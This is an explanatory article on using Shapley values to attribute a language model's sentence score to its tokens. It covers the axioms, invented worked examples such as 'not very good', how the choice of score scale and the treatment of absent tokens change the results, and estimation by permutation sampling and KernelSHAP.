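# Shapley Values for Token Importance in Language Models, and How Normalising the Scores Changes the Result

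## What does it mean to divide a sentence's score among its tokens?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can earn more together than apart. Researchers who study language models now apply the rule to tokens, which are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a model processes. The tokens are the players, and the result to be divided is the single number that the model produces for a whole text.

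Several kinds of model give a text a single number. A sentiment classifier gives a film review a probability of being positive, and a quality metric rates a machine translation. A reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to train a chatbot, scores each answer. This number is the *sentence score*, even when the text runs to several paragraphs. Nobody can tell from the score alone which words were responsible for it. An attribution method splits the score into signed numbers, one for each token, called the token's *attribution*.

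Dividing a sentence's score among its tokens takes some working out because language models do not simply add up fixed word weights. Chen and Guo (2026) show this in *Shapley in Context* with an example from finance. They used FinBERT, a classifier for financial text, and combined its outputs into one score between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). The sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scored about 0.94, with Shapley values of 0.95 for "strong" and 0.05 for "earnings". When they replaced "strong" with "stable", the score fell only to 0.87, but "stable" received 0.57 and the value for the unchanged word "earnings" rose to 0.34. They attribute this to "stable" being vague until a reader knows what is stable, so the two words affect the score jointly.

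### Averaging over orders of arrival

Dividing the score requires scoring parts of the text as well as the whole. A *coalition* is a subset of the tokens that stays in the text while the others are removed or replaced. The *value function* v(S) is the score the model gives when only the tokens in coalition S are present, and it depends on how the other tokens are removed or replaced. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is too many to score for texts of ordinary length, so people estimate the result.

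Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players join one at a time in a random order, and each arrival may change the total. A player's value is the average change he makes over all possible orders. In one of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each, the owner of the left glove completes a pair unless he arrives first. He completes one in four of the six orders, so his value is about 67 cents. Each of the others gets about 17 cents.

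For token i in a text of n tokens, the same definition reads:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of tokens that come before i in the order. This is the permutation form. Many orders put the same tokens before i, and grouping those orders together gives the subset form:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, derives the weight by counting orderings. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the remaining tokens after it. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order.

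Every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 gets the same total weight, 1/n, and the coalitions of that size share it equally. In a ten-token sentence, the change a token makes when it arrives first gets a weight of 1/10, as does the change it makes when it arrives last. Each of the 126 coalitions of four other tokens gets a weight of only 1/1,260. "Order" here means the order in which tokens enter the calculation, and every token that is present keeps its place in the text.

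### A worked example: "not very good"

Take the text "not very good" and an invented sentiment score on which positive numbers mean praise and negative numbers mean criticism. Suppose the eight coalitions have these scores:

| Tokens present | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.8 |
| not, very | −0.2 |
| not, good | −0.4 |
| very, good | 1.0 |
| not, very, good | −0.3 |

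Three tokens have six possible orders of arrival. Each row below gives the change in score as each token joins those already present.

| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "very" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| not, good, very | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| very, not, good | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| very, good, not | −1.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| good, not, very | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
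| good, very, not | −1.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | −0.733 | 0.067 | 0.367 |

The bottom row holds the Shapley values. They add up to −0.3, the score of the full text, because every row above also adds up to −0.3. The subset form gives the same answer with less repetition. For "not", the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for "very" alone and "good" alone, and 1/3 for the two together. Its value is therefore (−0.2)/3 + (−0.2)/6 + (−1.2)/6 + (−1.3)/3 = −0.733.

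"Good" gets a positive attribution even though the text is unfavourable. Its effect ranges from 1.0, when only "very" is present, to −0.2, when only "not" is, and the average of 0.367 does not match its effect in any of the six orders. Any method that gives each token a single number loses this information about how the effect varies.

### The four axioms

The reason to choose the Shapley value over other plausible averages is that it is the only rule that satisfies all four of a set of properties, or axioms.

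Efficiency means that the attributions add up to v(all tokens) minus v(no tokens). This rules out some natural alternatives, such as the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each of the four coalitions that a token can join. The three tokens then get −0.725, 0.075 and 0.375, which add up to −0.275 instead of the required −0.3.

Under symmetry, two tokens get equal attributions if they change the score by the same amount whichever other tokens are present. Two occurrences of the same word in a review can still get very different attributions, because each one's effect on the score depends on the words around it.

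A null player is a token that never changes the score, whatever other tokens are present, and its attribution must be zero. In the example, "very" has no effect alone or next to "not", but it is not a null player because it adds 0.2 to "good" and 0.1 to "not good".

Additivity applies to scores that are sums of other scores. If a reward is the sum of a helpfulness score and a politeness score, a token's attribution for the reward is the sum of its attributions for the two. Chen and Guo use the same property to study why a classifier scores one topic higher than another, by subtracting a token's attribution for the second topic from its attribution for the first.

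Only the Shapley value has all four properties. The proof starts with the simplest games, in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains every token of some group T, and 0 otherwise. Tokens outside T are null players and get zero. Tokens inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the 1 equally. These properties therefore determine every token's attribution in these games. As Sarpong and Commey recount, every value function that starts from zero can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such games, each multiplied by some number. Additivity, in the form that also covers multiplication by a number, then determines the attributions for every such value function.

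For "not very good", the numbers for single tokens are −0.2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 0.8 for "good". The numbers for pairs are −1.0 for "not" and "good", 0.2 for "very" and "good", and 0 for "not" and "very". The number for all three tokens is −0.1. "Good" gets its own 0.8, half of the −1.0 it shares with "not", half of the 0.2 it shares with "very", and a third of the −0.1 shared by all three, which adds up to 0.367 again.

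One might object to how this breakdown divides the −1.0, which is the effect of negation. Many readers would attribute all of it to "not", the word that does the negating, but the Shapley value attributes half of it to "good". Symmetry forces the equal split because each word is as necessary as the other in the simple game for this pair. The split is a convention about credit, and a person who rejects the convention has no reason to accept the number. The theorem can't show that the axioms suit the question at hand, only what follows from them.

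Authors differ in how many axioms they list. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* lists only three, in the version he credits to Shapley's 1953 paper. In that version, efficiency applies to every group of tokens that determines the score by itself, and requires the attributions within the group to add up to the group's score. If a token has no effect, the full text and the text without that token are both such groups and have the same score, so the token must get zero. This is the null-player property, which therefore needs no separate axiom.

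Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the theorem still holds if the axioms are assumed only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game at hand. A subgame here is the same scoring restricted to some of the sentence's tokens. An analyst with one model and one sentence therefore doesn't need to assume that the axioms hold for every possible value function.

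### From Shapley (1953) to SHAP (2017)

Shapley wrote about dividing payoffs among players, and researchers applied his idea to model predictions much later. Sarpong and Commey trace an early version to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who divided the difference between a model's expected output and its prediction for one input among that input's features, and sampled coalitions of features to avoid listing every coalition. Other researchers developed similar procedures, including Shapley regression values, which requires training a new model for every subset of features and is therefore impractical for a large language model.

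Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put this work in a common frame and named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They observed that six existing methods, three of them from outside game theory, all describe a prediction in the same form:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the output when no feature is known, and the other φs are the attributions. The six methods differ in how they find the φs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one choice of φs, the Shapley values, has three properties at once. Local accuracy means that the right-hand side adds up to the model's actual output when every feature is present. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets zero. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in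 the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. The proof builds on a theorem Young published in 1985.

The result made the Shapley value the reference point for a family of methods, but the value is unique only for a given value function, as Sarpong and Commey stress. Two analysts can compute exact Shapley values for the same sentence and model and still get different scores because they treated absent tokens differently.

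The terms can also be confusing, because "efficiency", "completeness" and "local accuracy" all refer to the sum property. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) equates local accuracy with "additivity", but Shapley used that word for a different axiom, about adding two games.

Enough variants for text followed that *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) could review the field and advise on which to use for language. The token version is now a standard exercise. For example, *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the Python library shapiq, treats each token of a film review as a player and the predicted sentiment as the payoff.

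### Baseline, sign and unit

An attribution is always a difference from a *baseline*, the input that stands for "no information". In the FinBERT example, the attributions were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". These add up to 0.98, although the sentence scored 0.94, because Chen and Guo's baseline, the sentence "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04, and the attributions divide the difference between the two scores. The words "The company reported" appear in both sentences, so their attribution is zero by construction, which is not evidence that the model ignores them.

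The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the attributions. Doubling every score would double them.

A positive attribution means that the token raised the score on average, compared with its absence. It does not mean that the word is favourable. Chen and Guo ran a topic classifier on the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" and recorded the probability of the topic "technology" for each combination of two words:

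| Words present | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 |
| AI | 0.82 |
| lending | 0.05 |
| AI and lending | 0.56 |

"Lending" lowered the probability by 0.19 without "AI" and by 0.26 with it, so its attribution is about −0.22. For the topic "finance", the same word in the same sentence has an attribution of 0.48. The sign of an attribution can therefore be interpreted only in relation to the score chosen for division. For models that write text, that score is often the log probability of a particular output. A positive value then means, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains, that the token made this output more probable than it was under the baseline.

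Attributions also have the same unit as the score. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for the software that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, divides the scores of two film reviews twice, first in probability and then in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative"). In the first review, one occurrence of "good" gets 0.268 in probability and 1.422 in log-odds. The larger number does not indicate a larger effect, because the two numbers are on different scales.

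The unit can change how tokens rank by the absolute size of their attributions. In the second review, "Worth" has the largest attribution in probability, at 0.164, ahead of "but" at −0.114. In log-odds, "but" ranks above "Worth", with −1.739 against 1.247. These figures are approximate because the software groups neighbouring tokens to save computing time, and the groups differ somewhat between the two runs. However, a gap of this size is unlikely to come from the grouping alone.

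Efficiency holds whether the score is in probabilities or log-odds. The tutorial converts to log-odds on the grounds that probabilities are not additive and that the conversion makes the attributions sum correctly. But the probability attributions it prints for the first review add up to 0.486, almost exactly the 0.487 difference between the score (0.924) and the baseline (0.437). A preference for log-odds therefore needs some other argument.

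The first review also shows that the attributions divide whatever score the model gave, even a mistaken one. The reviewer complains of "cheap cardboard sets" and "stilted dialogues", yet the classifier gave a 92% probability of "positive". The highest-scoring "good" comes from a remark about other people, who think that *Babylon 5* is good science fiction, so the attributions help identify a likely source of the mistake.

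### Comparing tokens from different sentences

Within one sentence, then, the numbers have a common baseline, a common unit and a fixed total. Across sentences these supports fall away, and the invented example is enough to show it. If an absent token is simply deleted, the table of coalition scores also gives the scores of shorter texts, and one can compute the attribution of "good" in each:

| Text | Sentence score | Attribution of "good" |
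|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| very good | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| not good | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| not very good | −0.3 | 0.367 |

The attributions in each of these texts add up to the sentence score, as efficiency requires. Yet "good" has four different attributions, and the axioms provide no basis for calling any of them its real weight or for converting one into another. The texts differ in length, score and the words around "good", all at the same time.

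Chen and Guo prove that if putting a word in place of its baseline raises one model's score by at least as much as another's in every context, then the word's attribution is at least as high in the first model. They apply this to two otherwise identical sentences, one about Amazon and one about Coca-Cola, by treating each sentence as a separate model. "Earnings" gets 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. However, a higher attribution does not prove that a word has a stronger effect in every context. They find no general guarantee for comparing different words in different models.

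Efficiency does not support most practical comparisons between token scores. For example, the two film reviews in the SHAP tutorial have different baselines, 0.437 and 0.461, and different totals to divide, 0.487 and 0.520. Efficiency only requires each review's scores to add up to that review's total, so it does not establish whether "good", at 0.268 in the first review, mattered more to the classifier than "Worth", at 0.164 in the second.

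## Which score is divided, and what counts as a missing token?

The Shapley formula requires a value function v(S), which the analyst has to define for a language model. The analyst chooses which output number to divide, what to put in place of absent tokens, and which pieces of text count as players.

### Logit, log-probability and probability

A model that chooses among outcomes, such as the classes of a classifier or the possible next words, first computes a raw score for each one, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

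pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log-probability of outcome k is zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its second term depends on the logits of every outcome. Suppose a prompt token raises all the logits by 3. The token gets an attribution of 3 if the analyst divides the logit of "Paris", but 0 if the analyst divides the log-probability, because the probability of "Paris" has not changed.

Probability and log-probability put outcomes in the same order, but equal changes in probability can be unequal changes in log-probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 both add 0.01 in probability, but the first adds 0.69 in log-probability and the second adds only 0.02. A Shapley value averages such changes over many coalitions, so the choice of scale affects which coalitions contribute most to the average.

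The topic classifier that Chen and Guo ran on "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" shows the effect on real output. Converting their four probabilities of "technology" to the other scales gives:

| Score divided | Change from "lending" without "AI" | Change from "lending" with "AI" | Attribution of "lending" | Attribution of "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
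| Log-probability | −1.57 | −0.38 | −0.97 | 1.82 |
| Log-odds | −1.79 | −1.28 | −1.53 | 2.93 |

"Lending" lowers the score more when "AI" is present if the score is measured in probability, but more when "AI" is absent on the other two scales. Whether "AI" softens the effect of "lending" therefore depends on the scale, even with the same model and the same four texts.

Even the sign of an attribution can depend on whether the score is in log-odds or probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived Shapley values for simple regression models with two independent features, using a value function that averages the output over the possible values of any absent feature. In log-odds, a feature at its average value gets an attribution of exactly zero. In probability, it gets a positive attribution if the model favours "yes" in the typical case, because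 uncertainty about the feature moves the average probability towards one half and learning its value removes that effect.

They also divided the final yes-or-no decision, and those attributions jump when a case crosses the threshold. Attributions are similarly coarse for commercial models that hide their probabilities, because an analyst can see only changes in the most likely token, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes.

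### How far the rankings agree in a text-writing model

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of this choice in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that routes each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen attributed each answer token's logit, log-probability and probability to the input, then compared the three rankings of the prompt tokens.

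Nguyen computed the attributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the score as the token vectors move from zero to their actual values. Nguyen therefore did not remove any tokens or compute Shapley values.

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
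| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A Spearman correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall tendency to agree. An overlap of 0.60 means that, on average, the two rankings shared three of their five highest-ranked tokens.

Agreement is lowest between dividing the probability and dividing the log-probability, although these two scores always rank the answers identically. At any single point, the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, which would leave the ranking of the prompt tokens unchanged. But Integrated Gradients adds up slopes at many points, and the probability differs between them, so points where the answer is unlikely count for little when the analyst divides the probability. Shapley values of the probability have the same problem, because coalitions where the answer is unlikely count for little.

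The exact correlations may not carry over to Shapley values or to other models, and some of the disagreement may be numerical error. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, where the model chose its experts afresh at each step, Nguyen found that the attributions missed the actual change in score by a median of 47% even with 200 steps. Still, the table is good evidence against treating the three scores as interchangeable.

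The usual score for a whole response is its log-probability given the prompt, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Nguyen keeps the original response fixed and rescores it after changing the prompt. If the model wrote a new response each time, the scores would no longer measure how the prompt affects the probability of the original response.

Some methods divide a measure of similarity instead. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, compare the class probabilities for the full input with those for each coalition:

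v(S) = 1 − min(JSD / ln 2, 1)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Under this score, a positive attribution means the feature helps preserve the model's original output, but doesn't show which class the feature favours. TokenSHAP, the method this one adapts, compares the texts of the responses instead.

### Deleting, masking and blocking tokens

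Deletion shortens the text and can break its grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" without "is". *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out that deletion also shifts the later tokens to new positions and requires splitting the text into tokens again.

Replacing a missing token with a mask token keeps the text the same length. SHAP's text masker uses the model's own mask token by default, or "..." if the model has none. It can also merge consecutive masks into one, which shortens the text.

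Keeping the length constant does not make the baseline neutral. In SHAP's *text plot* tutorial, a classifier scores three film reviews with every token replaced by a mask. These base values are −2.17, −0.72 and −2.18 in log-odds, which correspond to probabilities of "positive" of about 10%, 33% and 10%. According to an older version of the tutorial, they differ because this classifier tends to score longer reviews higher, and a fully masked review keeps its original length. The second review, which has the highest base value, is by far the longest.

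Whether a mask means "no information" depends on the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that it does for masked-diffusion models, which learn to write by filling in masked positions anywhere in a text. Autoregressive models, which write one token after another and include most chatbots, have no such trained baseline.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless defends mask tokens for language models in general, arguing that replacing "green" with [MASK] in "He is a green hand" removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. This is plausible for a model trained to fill masks, but the input is unnatural for a model that never learned what [MASK] stands for.

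Padding tokens, which normally fill out short texts so that a computer can process them in a batch, raise a similar problem. Software usually makes the model ignore them, so padding at the end of a text has the same effect as empty space. But in one test, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) kept the padding visible to the model to preserve length and positions, so the model had to process tokens it normally ignores.

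Another option, used in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, is to leave the token in place and block attention to it. Attention is the mechanism through which one position in the text uses information from others. This approach avoids both renumbering and re-tokenising.

A token can still affect the score after the analyst masks it. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) used zero vectors for absent tokens, but in classifiers that average the outputs from all positions, the masked positions still entered the average. The paper therefore applied the mask again after the model had processed the text.

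### Replacing tokens with other words

Replacing missing tokens with real words avoids strange symbols but has its own effects. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compares random replacement, which draws words without regard to the rest of the sentence, with conditional replacement, which draws words that fit the tokens still present.

In Lu's example, a sentiment classifier correctly labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the effect of "plot" in one context, Lu compared sentences produced by conditional replacement. "Plot is fun but brief" scored 0.03 for the negative class, and "practice is fun but brief" scored 0.51. "Plot" appears to lower the negative score by 0.48, although most of that difference may come from the odd word "practice". Lu, however, ranks "plot" as the second-strongest contributor to the negative label.

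Lu obtained that ranking by testing orders that language researchers had proposed, so it is not an independent fact about the model. The two scores still show how a replacement word can decide the result. To solve this problem, Lu proposes giving more weight to replacements that carry little information about the label. Large samples also reduce the problem but require more computation.

Conditional replacement can also give credit to a word that the model ignores. For example, an invented classifier scores 1 if the text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise. For the text "San Francisco", deletion gives "San" 0 and "Francisco" 1. If a language model instead fills the gaps, and always completes "San" with "Francisco", then either word alone scores 1. If the text with both words missing still scores 0, each word gets 0.5. "San" gets this credit because it predicts "Francisco", even though the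 classifier doesn't use "San".

Chen and Guo avoid sampling by writing a neutral replacement for each phrase. This method, *baseline Shapley*, uses the value function v(S) = f(x_S; x′_rest), where the model f scores a text with the original phrases in S and the replacement phrases x′ everywhere else. They applied it to a one-sentence description of a hedge fund that uses artificial intelligence and machine learning in its trading strategies. The topic classifier had assigned the sentence to technology with a probability of 64%. The baseline was "A firm that applies service to its operations". The phrase about artificial intelligence got 0.50 for technology, and "trading strategies" got only about 0.02.

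The hand-written baseline keeps most coalitions readable, but the 0.50 measures "artificial intelligence" relative to "service", and another neutral phrase could give a different number. This dependence on the baseline is sometimes useful. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a tutorial that replaces a place name with other place names, so that the attribution measures the effect of that place compared with others, rather than the effect of mentioning a place at all.

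| Treatment of an absent token | Length of the text | How natural the input is |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Shorter | Often ungrammatical |
| Mask token | Same, unless the software merges masks | Familiar only to models trained with masks |
| Visible padding or zero vector | Same | Unfamiliar to most models |
| Blocked attention | Same positions | Original words with unusual gaps |
| Random word | Same or nearly so | Often nonsensical |
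| Word chosen to fit the context | Same or nearly so | Usually readable, with a meaning of its own |
| Hand-written neutral phrase | Can change by a few words | Readable if the writer checks the combinations |

### How much the treatment of absence matters

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied missingness bias, the distortion that placeholders cause. In a medical imaging example, a classifier detected a brain tumour in the intact scan but labelled the scan "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant parts, although the tumour was still visible. For text, they replaced between 0% and 90% of the words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the bias by comparing how often a model chose each answer class for intact and damaged inputs, and report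 that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed.

This is a serious problem for Shapley values because, on average, about half of the other tokens are missing when a token is added, so much of each attribution comes from heavily damaged texts. The measure is imperfect, though, because a shift in the answers can come from missing information as well as from strange input. A sensible reader who could see only a tenth of the words would also fall back on the most common answer.

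Studies that compare treatments directly have found more stable results. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate-speech detection, mask tokens and words generated by a language model gave different values but the same overall trends. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocking attention with substituting random words when testing explanation methods. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B. Random words gave slightly less faithful explanations for GPT-2, but the methods performed the same relative to one another. The later *Jacobian Scopes* switched from zero vectors to visible padding, and one of its own methods remained best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

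These results concern trends and comparisons between methods. A researcher asking which of two methods is better may get the same answer with masks as with padding. The results give much less support to a claim about one token in one sentence, where Lu's single replacement word produced a difference of 0.48.

### Which pieces of text are the players

The players can be tokens, words, phrases or larger units. For a model that reads table rows as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private", Chaudhary and colleagues treat each whole field as a player. They point out that removing only the "5" from "50" can leave an invalid age of 0, which can trigger false output unrelated to the importance of the age field. When a field is absent, they omit all of it and leave the surrounding instructions in place.

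In an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on two datasets, one about income and one about heart disease, removing fields in the order of their attributions lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them at random. This supports the attributions as a whole, but it doesn't show whether using whole fields as players helps, because the comparison did not include the same method with single tokens as players.

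Changing the units also changes the attributions of pieces that the analyst left alone. In the invented example "not very good", the separate attributions were −0.733 for "not", 0.067 for "very" and 0.367 for "good". If "not very" is a single player, it gets −0.65 instead of the −0.667 its parts add up to, and "good" falls by 0.017 to 0.35. The total is still −0.3. Joining the parts of a word before the calculation is therefore different from adding their attributions afterwards.

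The analyst must also decide which parts of the text stay fixed and so get no attribution, like "The company reported" in the FinBERT example. This choice matters most when a model writes an answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the prompt and the answer so far.

When Nguyen let all of these tokens receive attribution, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Someone who wanted to know which part of the question led to the answer could easily misread that result. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the previous ranking, and a top-five overlap of 0.56. These figures again come from Integrated Gradients.

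### Rescaling the score before dividing it

Analysts often adjust the score before they attribute it, for example to put different tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Some adjustments are harmless. Suppose u(S) = a·v(S) + b, with the same a and b for every coalition. The change when token i joins is then:

u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) = [a·v(S ∪ {i}) + b] − [a·v(S) + b] = a·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The constant b cancels, and every change is multiplied by a. A Shapley value is an average of these changes, so it is also multiplied by a. The attributions within the sentence keep their signs, order and ratios if a is positive, but their signs reverse if a is negative.

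The shapiq sentiment tutorial uses the simplest case, shifting the score so that a fully masked sentence gets 0. This shift leaves every Shapley value unchanged.

*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) uses both constants. The study asked which word positions a model relies on when it identifies grammatical features such as tense, and it rescaled accuracy as follows:

v(S) = 100 − 100 × (Acc_S − Acc_all masked) / (Acc_full − Acc_all masked)

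The result is 0 at the model's full accuracy and 100 at its accuracy with everything masked. Within one task, this only changes the unit. The scale factor a differs between tasks because it depends on how much accuracy the model loses when everything is masked, so ten points of blame can mean a large loss of accuracy in one task and a small one in another.

The same algebra helps to assess the correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose for missingness bias. They replace the vector of logits z with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on the intact ones. If W and b are the same for all coalitions, b has no effect on the Shapley values of the logits, and W only mixes each token's attributions for the different classes. But they recommend separate corrections for different shares of missing input, so the adjustment varies with coalition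 size and this result no longer applies.

An adjustment that isn't of the form a·v + b generally produces a new game whose Shapley values are not a constant multiple of the old ones. Softmax and the logarithm don't have this form, which is why the rows of the "AI lending" table are not multiples of one another.

Chaudhary and colleagues include another such step when they divide each class's probability by the total for all candidate classes. Suppose a coalition gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.02, with the rest on irrelevant words, and adding a field raises these to 0.30 and 0.10. The rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75 both times, so the field appears to change nothing in that coalition, although "yes" has become five times as likely.

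Dividing by the number of tokens present is an especially tempting adjustment, because it looks like a correction for length. Take an invented text of two tokens, A and B, whose effects simply add up to give the total score:

| Tokens present | Total score | Average score per present token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 5 | 2.5 |

For the total score, A always adds 4 and B always adds 1, so these are their Shapley values. For the average score, each token's value is the mean of its effect when it arrives first and its effect when it arrives second:

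A: ½ × [(4 − 0) + (2.5 − 1)] = 2.75

B: ½ × [(1 − 0) + (2.5 − 4)] = −0.25

The values add up to 2.5, as efficiency requires, but B's value is now negative. B still adds 1 to the total in every coalition, but its attribution is negative because joining A lowers the average by 1.5, more than the 1 it adds on its own. Dividing the original attributions by 2 would have given 2 and 0.5, which also add up to 2.5 and keep the original signs and ratio.

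The order of operations matters less when the divisor is the length of a fixed response. Suppose a model has written a 20-token answer and the players are the prompt tokens. The analyst may divide the answer's log-probability by 20 to get an average per answer token. Every coalition has the same divisor, because removing prompt tokens doesn't shorten the answer. This is the harmless case with a = 1/20 and b = 0, and a prompt token's attribution of 4 becomes 0.2. If the model instead writes a new answer for each coalition, the divisor can vary, and dividing by length creates a new game.

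## How are Shapley values estimated for real sentences?

The exact Shapley formula needs a score for all 2ⁿ coalitions of a text's n tokens. None can be skipped, because every coalition's score has a nonzero weight in every token's attribution. A 20-token sentence has 1,048,576 coalitions, which take about three hours to score at 100 model calls a second. A 30-token sentence has over a billion, which take about four months. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that running a language model is computationally demanding even without these repeated calls.

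### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimate follows the definition but uses a random sample of token orders instead of all of them. The analyst scores the text after each token is added, then averages each token's effect on the score over the sampled orders. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) traces this kind of sampling to a 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada.

Every order begins with the empty text and ends with the full text, so these two scores can be reused and m orders of n tokens require m(n − 1) + 2 model calls. The estimates always add up to the correct total, v(all tokens) − v(no tokens), because each intermediate score within an order is added once and subtracted once.

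A correct total doesn't mean that the individual values are accurate. In the invented example "not very good", if the analyst samples only the orders "not, very, good" and "very, good, not", the estimates are −0.75 for "not", 0 for "very" and 0.45 for "good". These add up to the correct total of −0.3, but the exact values are −0.733, 0.067 and 0.367.

The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of random orders sampled. The effect of "good" has a standard deviation of about 0.51 over the six possible orders, so sampling 100 orders gives a standard error of about 0.05, and halving that error requires 400 orders. For a 20-token sentence, 100 orders require 1,902 model calls.

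Running each order in reverse as well often makes the estimates more accurate. The order "not, very, good" and its reverse give −0.75 for "not", 0.1 for "very" and 0.35 for "good", which are closer to the exact values than the estimates from the first pair of orders. "Not" comes before "good" in one order and after it in the other, so the pair splits the effect of their combination equally, as the Shapley value does. Only effects that depend on three or more tokens still cause errors.

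Many studies use far fewer calls than this. According to *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), common practice for p tokens is to sample only 2p + 1 coalitions, which takes roughly as many calls as one order and its reverse. A sample this small can easily give the wrong sign for a token whose effect varies as much as that of "good".

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the attributions whose sums best match the coalition scores, by minimising

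Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(no tokens) − Σ φᵢ ]²

The outer sum runs over the coalitions, and the inner sum runs over the tokens in S. The weights are

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula would give the empty text and the full text infinite weight, so KernelSHAP treats them as constraints instead. The prediction for the empty text must be exact, and the attributions must add up to v(all tokens) − v(no tokens).

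With three tokens, the six other coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and one can solve the regression by hand. "Not" alone scores −0.2, which suggests an attribution of −0.2. "Very good" scores 1.0 and the full text scores −0.3, which suggests −1.3 for "not". The best fit is the midpoint, −0.75. The same reasoning gives 0.05 for "very" and 0.35 for "good". These three numbers add up to −0.35, which is 0.05 too low, so the constraint adds a third of 0.05 to each, giving the exact Shapley values.

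For longer texts, the analyst samples coalitions and fits the regression to the sample. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. In a 20-token sentence, a coalition of one token has almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten, although there are far more coalitions of ten. The amount of computation depends on how many coalitions the analyst chooses to sample, which must be enough to determine all the attributions. The constraint makes the estimates add up even when the sample is tiny.

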